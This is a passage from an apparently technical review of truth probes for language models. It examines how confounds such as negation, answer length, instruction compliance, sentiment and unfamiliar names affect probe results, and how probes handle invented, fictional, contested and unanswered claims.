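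The layer also matters for negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures the two directions that Bürger and colleagues described, a general truth direction and one that changes sign under negation. At layer 7, the sign-changing direction explains about 38% of the truth-related variation in hidden states, and the general direction about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominates. The paper concludes that probes on early layers mainly capture whether a sentence contains a negation. More precisely, the sign-changing direction tracks whether the statement would be true without its "not".

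*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) finds three orthogonal directions in Llama-2. One tracks whether a statement is true, one whether it would be true without its negation, and one whether it is negated. A probe that read only the negation direction would perform at chance on a dataset with equal numbers of true and false negated statements, but would do well on TruthfulQA.

### Answer length

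An answer's length can affect whether it is labelled right or wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-examined detectors of false answers that need no labelled training data, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of questions. Earlier evaluations had often marked an answer as wrong if it had a low ROUGE score, which measures how many words it shares with a reference answer. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below the usual cut-off, whether or not they were right, so any detector that responded to length could predict the labels.

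One such detector, Eigenscore, measures how much hidden states vary when a model answers the same question several times. For Mistral on the NQ-Open questions, its AUROC was 0.873 with the ROUGE labels but 0.669 with labels from another language model that judged the answers.

Even with these better labels, wrong answers tended to be longer. The table shows average AUROCs over the three sets of questions.

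| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy (how far sampled answers differ in meaning) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length across several answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

For each model, one of the length measures did better than Eigenscore. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so much of its success may come from length. None of these detectors is a supervised truth probe, but length can also confound the results of a truth probe tested on a model's own answers, and a word count would be a simple baseline.

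*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) ran a similar check on 22 detectors, including the kind of probe that Azaria and Mitchell introduced. In four of its six datasets, the prompt contained both the correct and the false answer. A control that measures the overlap in wording between the false answer and the reference, without using a language model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. The paper's own probe, DRIFT, which reads how hidden states change between upper layers, scored 0.96 there. When the model wrote its own answers instead, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62.

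The control needs the reference answer, so its score doesn't show that a probe without that answer could use the same cue. Not every probe uses an available cue, either. Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored only 0.54 on HaluEval in the original format. On TruthfulQA it scored 0.75, not far above the 0.715 that Namjoo and colleagues got from six features.

Its best result was 0.91 on HaluBench, but length may explain much of that score. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as free of such artefacts, but Namjoo and colleagues found that it took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples, with their labels, from HaluEval QA, and that the six features reach an AUROC of 0.971 on the copied part. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own text control also scored 0.77 on HaluBench, although a diagram in the same paper shows about 0.50. On RAGTruth, where experts annotated answers that models had written from source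 documents, the same probe scored 0.46.

### Features that never varied in training

A probe can respond to a conspicuous feature even if its training labels were unrelated to that feature. In the compliance test by von Klinski and colleagues, the prompt is to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, and the false one, "[11]", follows it. The probe trained on bare statements about cities and Spanish words had an AUROC of 0.070 on Llama 3.3 70B, so it almost always ranked the false answer higher.

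None of the probe's training statements came with an instruction to follow or break. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that later training, which rewards chatbots for both honesty and obedience, links the two in the hidden states. Compliance might also affect a probe for a simple geometric reason. If following an instruction adds a vector v to the hidden state, it changes the probe's weighted sum by θ·v. When compliance never varies in the training data, nothing in the data pushes this product towards zero.

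All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on this test. The exception, trained on "yes" and "no" answers to "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956, but it ranked true and false answers the wrong way round on some of the other tests. Researchers therefore have to vary features of the prompt that seem irrelevant, as well as balance the style of the training statements.

### Contrast-consistent search

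An unsupervised probe has no labels, so a pattern in the labels cannot mislead it. The best-known method is contrast-consistent search, from Burns and colleagues, whose loss function came up earlier in connection with popular belief. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Write each question with both of its answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record a hidden state for each version. Subtract the average "yes" state from all the "yes" states and the average "no" state from all the "no" states, so that the final word no longer separates the two groups.
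3. Fit a linear probe whose outputs p⁺ and p⁻ for the two versions minimise (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².
4. Average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get the probability that the answer is "yes".

The first term in step 3 is the consistency term, and the second is the confidence term. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and the probability of "yes" is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85.

A perfect probe and one that gets every answer backwards both have a loss of zero, so the method doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test set and reported the better one, which uses a little label information.

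Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the method was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs, adjusted for their bias towards particular answers, and 83.7% for a supervised probe. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. These results suggest that the method often finds something close to the right answer. In two of the ten datasets, however, the task was to say whether a film or product review was positive, so the "truth" there was the sentiment of the review.

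### Why the loss does not single out truth

The earlier proof showed that a probe for any yes/no property of the questions can have zero loss. Farquhar and colleagues extended this to imperfect probes. They first made the confidence term symmetric, because the original one rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1:

min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

Now choose any question and replace both outputs with one minus their value:

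| | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
| After | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |

The answer changes from "yes" to "no", but the loss stays at 0.02. The same change can be made to each question independently, so any trained probe can be turned into one that gives any chosen pattern of answers with exactly the same loss.

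This does not prove that training will find such a probe. A linear probe can only use properties that the hidden states represent linearly, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unable to detect many of the patterns. Which property the probe detects depends on the prompt, the details of training and what is prominent in the hidden states.

### Distractors that win

Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of a random half of their film-review prompts for Chinchilla-70B and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Two other unsupervised methods, k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the direction of greatest variation), then separated "Banana" from "Shed" accurately, but their accuracy on the reviews' sentiment dropped to 50%. Contrast-consistent search, trained 50 times from different random starting values, gave mixed results, and a substantial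 number of those probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

A probe that used only the final word could not do this, because both versions of a question end in the same word, and giving them the same output violates the consistency term. The probe must have detected a combination of words, giving high scores to "positive" followed by "Banana" and to "negative" followed by "Shed". The model's hidden states evidently represent even this arbitrary combination clearly enough for a linear probe to find it.

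The same point applies to the experiment in which the expert Alice gives a verdict on each review. The probes predicted her verdict, but Farquhar and colleagues note that they may only have detected whether the answer repeated the word she used. If so, the result shows that repetition is conspicuous but provides little evidence about whether the model represents Alice's opinion.

In T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the effect became clear only when the prompt stated Alice's view several times. Supervised logistic regression on the same kind of hidden states worked well throughout, so the hidden states contained the correct answers, but the unsupervised methods failed to find them.

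Farquhar and colleagues also found that contrast-consistent search and PCA agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. PCA takes the difference between the two versions of each question but does not use consistency. The success of contrast-consistent search may therefore come mostly from the paired prompts rather than the loss function.

### Opinions, punctuation and politics

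Few real datasets label their items with random words. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used more realistic distractors and a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B. They took problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. For each problem, they picked one of the two solutions at random and gave it a conspicuous feature:

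| Added feature | What changed | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A character in the prompt agrees with the solution | Over 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Under 5 points |
| Tense | Past or future tense instead of present | Under 2 points |

These drops understate how often the feature determined the answer, because a method that follows a random feature is still right half the time. If a method is normally 85% accurate but follows the character on a share q of the problems, its accuracy is 0.85(1 − q) + 0.5q. A drop of 10 points would then mean that it follows the character on about 29% of the problems.

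The second test used LIAR, a set of claims from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with one label for accuracy and an uncorrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's predictions matched the political label better than the accuracy label, as they should. When the prompt was about factual correctness, the predictions still matched the political label better for every method except ensembles that combined many PCA directions.

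One of the methods that failed was a supervised truth probe, which Canavan and colleagues had trained on Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons and then applied to the political claims. Labels can prevent a probe from learning politics instead of truth only if the labelled statements vary in political leaning, and statements such as "51 is larger than 37" have none.

The experiment doesn't show why the probe tracked political leaning rather than truth. A model with 8 billion parameters may lack the information to judge whether a particular senator's claim about a budget was accurate, whereas the claim's wording usually reveals its leaning. Repeating the test on political claims that the model judges correctly when asked directly would show whether the probe still tracks leaning when the model has the relevant information.

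A third test gave a similar result for tone. Canavan and colleagues examined predictions of whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit, using a dataset in which some comments were toxic (rude or abusive). Except with one prompting method, the predictions matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

### Sentiment

Canavan and colleagues list sentiment among the features that could be more prominent than truth. They did not test it, but there are good reasons to expect it to be prominent. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They used short template reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", each with a matching negative version.

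Five methods of finding a sentiment direction, including difference in means and logistic regression, gave similar results. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the cosine similarities between their directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, compared with at most 0.02 for a random direction. Although the directions came from a few dozen adjectives, they also separated positive from negative words in ordinary web text.

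The models used this direction. When Tigges and colleagues removed it from Pythia's hidden states, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying real film reviews. Removing it only at the commas caused nearly half of this loss. The model apparently gathers the sentiment of a clause at the punctuation mark that ends it. Truth probes often read the hidden state at a statement's closing full stop, which therefore probably contains information about sentiment.

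Negation also changes where words fall along the sentiment direction. In GPT-2 Small, words such as "fail" and "doubt" started out negative, but in phrases such as "never fail" and "don't doubt", most had turned positive by the tenth layer. A probe that tracked sentiment would therefore respond to whether the whole phrase was positive rather than to individual negative words.

No published test appears to have checked whether truth probes score pleasant falsehoods above unpleasant truths. The answer is also hard to infer from the usual training data. Statements about cities, chemical elements and Spanish words are mostly neutral, so a probe is unlikely to learn sentiment from their labels. But the compliance test shows that a probe can respond strongly to a feature absent from its training data.

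A direct test would be simple to build, because the same verb can be good news in a true statement and in a false one:

| | … survived | … died |
|---|---|---|
| The crew of Apollo 13 … | True | False |
| The crew on Challenger's last flight … | False | True |

A probe that detected only how pleasant a statement is would have an AUROC of 0.5 on all four statements and 0 on the Challenger pair, while a truth probe would score 1 on both. Researchers would need many such pairs, preferably about less famous events, because the true versions here are also the familiar ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) already uses pairs that describe the same event positively and negatively. Adding truth labels to such pairs would provide the missing comparison.

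If a truth probe depended on sentiment, removing one sentiment direction would probably not fix it. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) removed such a direction from Qwen3-4B's hidden states and trained a new sentiment probe on what remained. The AUROC fell only from 0.909 to 0.907. This is compatible with the large effect that Tigges and colleagues found, because they measured how well the model itself could classify reviews after the removal, and the model could not retrain to use the remaining sentiment information. A newly trained truth probe could use that information, so balancing sentiment in the training statements would be safer than deleting a direction.

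## Claims that are unverifiable, contested or unanswered

A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones returns a score for any text, including claims that are neither. For example, a computer program made up both names in the sentence "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". If a probe scores this sentence 0.1 and its negation 0.9, the difference probably comes from the word "not", because Staakess has no location for the model to have learned. When a claim has no truth value, or none that the model could have learned, its score shows what else the probe responds to.

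A "neither" statement is one that the evidence available to the model does not show to be true or false. There are at least four kinds, which differ in how much training text there is about them.

| Kind | Example | Truth value | Training text about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. | Depends on the theory of meaning | None |
| Fiction | Smallville is located in Kansas. | True in the Superman stories, not in the real world | Plenty |
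| Contested or evaluative claim | Eating meat is wrong. | Disputed | Plenty, on both sides |
| Unanswered question | There is life beneath the surface of Mars. | True or false, but nobody knows which | Plenty, mostly hedged |

Even for invented entities, philosophers disagree about whether a sentence is false or neither true nor false. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that "The present King of France is bald" is false because France has no king. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that it is neither true nor false. On Russell's view, the sentence about Staakess is also false and its negation can be read as true, so a probe could defensibly score the sentence 0.1 and its negation 0.9.

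### Three assumptions behind two-way probes

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, reject three assumptions that they find in most work on truth probes:

1. Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis. A probe built this way has no place for a statement about which the model has no information.
2. The researcher's labels match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false on any map, but a model that never met the name Bissau has no basis for a verdict. A score between 0 and 1 isn't automatically a degree of confidence either.
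3. The last token carries the whole signal.

They define three outcomes instead of two. A statement is true for the model if what the model has learned gives it enough support, false if its negation has enough support, and neither if both fall short. They write support as a probability, which causes a difficulty because the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. With both thresholds at 0.8, the "neither" statements would be those with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and a single axis could hold all three groups. A second axis is useful only if the model represents evenly balanced evidence, as for a coin toss, differently from no evidence, as for Staakess.

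### A probe with three answers

Their probe, sAwMIL, uses multiple-instance learning. Ordinary training attaches a label to one hidden state. Multiple-instance learning attaches it to a "bag", here the hidden states of all the tokens in a statement, and assumes only that a positive bag contains at least one positive token. To detect "true", the training goes through three stages:

1. Fit a support vector machine, a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Each token of a negative statement should score −1 or less. The tokens of a positive statement need only average (2 − n)/n, where n is their number. With ten tokens, this is the average of one +1 and nine −1s, or −0.8.
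2. Score every token in the positive statements. Keep a token as positive only if it is among the highest-scoring share and belongs to the part that settles the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Relabel all the others as negative.
3. Train an ordinary support vector machine on the individual tokens with their new labels.

Two more probes, for "false" and "neither", go through the same stages. A softmax function then turns the three rescaled scores z into probabilities:

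p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Scores of 2 for "true", 0 for "false" and −1 for "neither" become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use conformal prediction to decide whether these probabilities are clear enough for the probe to return a label. They give each candidate label y a misfit score, (1 − (p_y − the largest other probability))/2. In the example, "true" scores 0.14 and "false" scores 0.86. They compute the same score for the correct labels of a separate set of calibration statements, and keep a candidate label if more than about 10% of those scores are at least as high as its own. If exactly one label remains, the probe returns it. Otherwise it abstains.

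The surviving labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average, provided the new statements come from the same source as the calibration statements. A probe calibrated on statements about cities therefore has no such guarantee for moral claims or election forecasts.

### Results on invented names

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters on statements about cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They invented names with a program that learns which letter sequences follow one another in real names. Of the 500 city names they generated, 219 remained after they removed names that appeared in a geographical database and names that a web search showed to be real or within a letter or two of a real one.

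They gave the two-way probes a third answer by applying conformal prediction to "true" and "false" and counting every abstention as "neither". The table shows the Matthews correlation coefficient, averaged over the 16 models, which is 1 if every label is right and about 0 for guessing. The last row is calculated for a hypothetical probe that labels every true and false statement correctly but splits the "neither" statements evenly between "true" and "false".

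| Method | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way probe, without abstention | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Difference in means, with abstention | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Asking the model | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Hypothetical: perfect on true and false, never "neither" | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

On cities, the difference-in-means probe scored about the same as the hypothetical probe would. It evidently separated true from false locations well and classed most invented cities as one or the other. In Llama-3-8B, most invented cities landed in the ranges that conformal prediction treats as confidently true or confidently false, rather than near the middle. Training a two-way probe does not push statements about invented cities towards the middle.

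Not every two-way probe failed like this. The type that Bürger and colleagues introduced scored between 0.47 and 0.95 on cities, depending on the model, and it could reach 0.95 only by abstaining on nearly all the invented names.

The comparison also favours the three-way probe because its training data included statements labelled "neither", while the two-way probes' training data did not. A simpler three-way support vector machine that read only the last token did about as well on that token, though it transferred less well to other topics. Most of the gain on familiar topics therefore seems to come from the third label rather than from multiple-instance learning.

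sAwMIL scored almost the same on the last token as on whole statements, so the results are little evidence against probing only the last token. Its advantage should be greater in running text, where the ends of claims aren't marked. In one example, a difference-in-means probe on Llama-3-8B gave a false claim about a city a score of 0.39 at the full stop and 0.95 at the question mark that ended the text.

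### Are true and false really separate directions?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood as opposites, because the directions of the "true" and "false" probes were far from opposite. But the way the probes were trained could produce this result even if truth and falsehood were opposites. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" statements at (0, 1). A support vector machine that separates the true point from the other two has the direction (1, −1), and one that separates the false point has the direction (−1, −1). These directions are at right angles because each probe also has to exclude the "neither" statements, which tilts both directions away from them.

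In a further test, researchers shifted a hidden state just before the deciding word and compared the effects on the correct word and a random one. At the larger of two strengths, shifting along sAwMIL's "true" direction affected the two words significantly differently in 41 of 48 model-topic combinations, compared with 24 for the difference-in-means direction. Correct words are usually also more likely than random ones, so the test doesn't separate truth from likelihood. It also left out the "neither" direction, so it gives no evidence that a model uses that signal when it writes.

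### No truth value or just a strange name?

The "neither" probe may be detecting unfamiliar names. For the medical statements, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept only real drugs and diseases whose names appear in a set of common text collections, and they chose the invented names because nobody uses them. The statements labeled "neither" are therefore also the ones with names that don't appear in ordinary text.

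Dies and colleagues averaged the token probabilities of the words that name the things in each statement. For the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 0.24 for true city statements, 0.23 for false ones, 0.17 for fictional ones and 0.02 for invented ones, so a probe could find most of the invented cities from likelihood alone.

A three-way probe could be detecting made-up names even if it transfers between topics. Without abstention, a probe trained on words scored 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on medicines, and one trained on cities scored 0.62 on medicines and 0.63 on words. But the names in the "neither" statements came from the same kind of generator for all three topics, so a detector of made-up names would also transfer.

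A better test would use familiar names in claims that nobody can check, such as "Napoleon had an even number of hairs on his head at Waterloo". A probe that detects missing evidence should classify these claims as "neither", unlike one that detects unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for more natural examples, such as facts from after a model's training.

### Relabelling invented and fictional claims

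Fiction provides statements about familiar things that are neither true nor false. Dies and colleagues collected fictional places such as Bikini Bottom, fictional diseases, and words from Roald Dahl and from the invented languages Dothraki and Na'vi. They put these into the same sentence templates as the real and invented names. They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then relabelled one group of the neither-true-nor-false statements as true and trained it again. The hidden states stay fixed, so any change in how the probe classifies genuinely true statements comes from the new labels.

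In the first version of the study, *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), relabelling the invented words changed the verdict on 40.6% of true statements about word meanings. Relabelling fictional words changed 8.2% according to the paper, although the counts in its table give 9.0%. Dies and colleagues took the difference between invented and fictional words as a sign that unfamiliar claims disturb a model's representation of truth more than familiar fiction does.

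The proposed explanation is that a probe can move its boundary around a distant group of statements without disturbing the true ones. Invented city statements lay at an average distance of 0.58 from true statements, almost as close as false statements (0.40), while fictional statements lay much further away (2.28). But the experiment did not isolate the effect of distance, because it relabelled 1,752 invented city statements and only 700 fictional ones. The invented names also had nearly the same letter-pair frequencies as real ones, while the fictional names did not, so odd spelling could account for some of the distance.

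The latest version covers 21 models instead of 16 and adds invented names that imitate the spelling of the fictional ones. The table shows the percentage of true statements whose verdict changed, calculated from the published counts. The random vectors are a control: they have no meaning but match the average and spread of real hidden states.

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Words |
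|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names, spelled like real ones | 4.3% | 8.6% | 15.0% |
| Invented names, spelled like fictional ones | 3.3% | 5.4% | 10.5% |
| Fiction | 4.3% | 5.9% | 12.3% |
| Random vectors | 2.6% | 4.3% | 7.8% |

The 40% figure no longer holds, and most of the contrast with fiction has disappeared. On every topic, invented names spelled like the fictional ones changed slightly fewer verdicts than fiction did.

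Dies and colleagues now put more weight on true statements that the probe first accepted and then rejected, which they consider the more serious kind of instability. For word meanings, the probe made this reversal on 4.1% of true statements after relabelling names spelled like real ones, 4.2% after relabelling fiction and 3.9% after relabelling random vectors. Relabelling the random vectors, which have no meaning, therefore caused about as many reversals as relabelling unfamiliar claims.

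The choice of probe mattered more than the choice of statements. When a difference-in-means probe replaced sAwMIL, relabelling the random vectors made the probe reject 73% of the true word statements, almost certainly because the vectors shifted the average of the "true" group away from the statements that are actually true. The method therefore measures the probe's stability as much as the model's.

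### Contested and evaluative claims

There is much less evidence about contested claims. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad deliberately used only statements with a clear, checkable answer, and Dies and colleagues leave disputed, opinion-based and changing claims to future work. The political claims that Canavan and colleagues used had accuracy labels from fact-checkers, so the finding that a probe followed political leaning does not show how the probe would score a question of pure values.

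In the latest version of their study, Dies and colleagues took the true statements that the probe stopped accepting, grouped them by the similarity of their hidden states, had a Claude model describe each group, and merged similar descriptions by hand. Rare or archaic words were a theme in 19 of the 21 models, and technical terms in 18. Politically sensitive categories, such as whether the Taliban is a religious movement, were a theme in five models, and cases with two defensible categories, such as whether the star Rigel is a "binary" or a "double star", in four. Obscurity seems to affect the probe in more models than controversy does, but dictionary entries contain few controversies.

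Better data cannot settle how to label moral claims. Moral realists hold that "Eating meat is wrong" is true or false, while expressivists hold that it expresses an attitude and does not state a fact. Labeling the sentence "neither" in a dataset assumes expressivism, and labeling it "true" or "false" assumes both realism and an answer to the moral question.

Researchers could still study what moves a probe's score on such claims without labelling them. For example, they could compare four sentences:

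| | … is good | … is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kindness … | Widely accepted | Widely rejected |
| Cruelty … | Widely rejected | Widely accepted |

Each word appears once in an accepted sentence and once in a rejected one, so a probe that added up the pleasantness of the words would give the two groups the same average score. If the accepted sentences scored higher, the probe could be tracking moral truth, popular belief or the likelihood of the text. Surveys and log probabilities would help separate popular belief from likelihood. Popular belief and moral truth would still be confounded, because the only moral claims researchers can label without much dispute are the ones nearly everyone accepts.

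Claims that divide opinion avoid the tie between truth and popular belief. If a probe's scores on these claims rose with the share of survey respondents who agreed, the probe would be responding to opinion, unless the majority happened to be right each time.

### Questions that nobody has answered yet

Statements about the future can eventually be labeled true or false. Researchers could score a set of them with a fixed model, wait a year and check the outcomes. High accuracy would not be evidence that the probe detects truth, because the model cannot have learned facts that did not exist when its training ended. If the more foreseeable outcome happens 80% of the time, a probe that detects only plausibility will be 80% accurate. The same problem applies to the falsehoods about later events that Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe missed, since those events were still in the future when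 the model's training ended.

Open problems in mathematics can stop being valid examples of unanswered questions, even though their answers do not depend on the date. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was the standard example until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Understanding AI (2026) reported the release in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was written in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify step by step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Any test set that lists the hypothesis as unanswered now contains an error.

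The label "neither" was doubtful even before the proof, because an unproved claim can be well supported. Mathematicians had checked trillions of cases and most expected the hypothesis to be true, so a model trained on their writing may have had enough support to count it as true under Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's definition.

The change of status also allows a small experiment. The hypothesis was true all along, so if the same kind of probe scores it higher in models trained after November 2026 than in older ones, the rise must come from what people now write about it or from other differences between the models. A conjecture that experts expected to be true but that later turned out false would be more informative. A high score in a model trained before the refutation would show that the probe was tracking expert opinion or misleading evidence rather than the truth.

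### What a score near 0.5 can mean

It is tempting to read a middling score as the model's uncertainty. A linear probe gives 0.5 to every hidden state on its boundary, however different those states are in other respects. Suppose a probe adds a truth signal to a signal from some rival property, such as likelihood, and applies the function σ to the sum:

| Statement | Truth signal | Rival signal | Score |
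|---|---|---|---|
| This fair coin will land heads. | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Eating meat is wrong (if it has no truth value). | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A bear served in the Polish army. | +2 | −2 | 0.5 |

The coin toss is uncertain, the moral claim has no truth value on this assumption, and Staakess is unfamiliar. The statement about the bear is true, and the model may have learned it, but its improbability cancels the truth signal. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also raise the possibility that the probe cannot separate true statements from false ones in that region of the hidden states.

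Calibration helps with only some of these cases. For coin tosses and obscure but real cities, researchers can check whether about half of the statements that score 0.5 are true. They cannot do this for statements about the invented city of Staakess or for claims without a truth value, because there is no proportion of true statements to compare with the score.

Adding evidence to the prompt would separate some of the others. If the prompt reports that the coin landed heads, or describes Staakess as a town in Marbate, a probe that measures what the model accepts should move well above 0.5. If the score does not move, the probe probably does not work on that kind of statement. For the bear, researchers could compare several wordings of the same fact. Real uncertainty about the fact should leave the score near 0.5 for every wording, so a score that rises with the likelihood of the wording suggests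 a rival signal.
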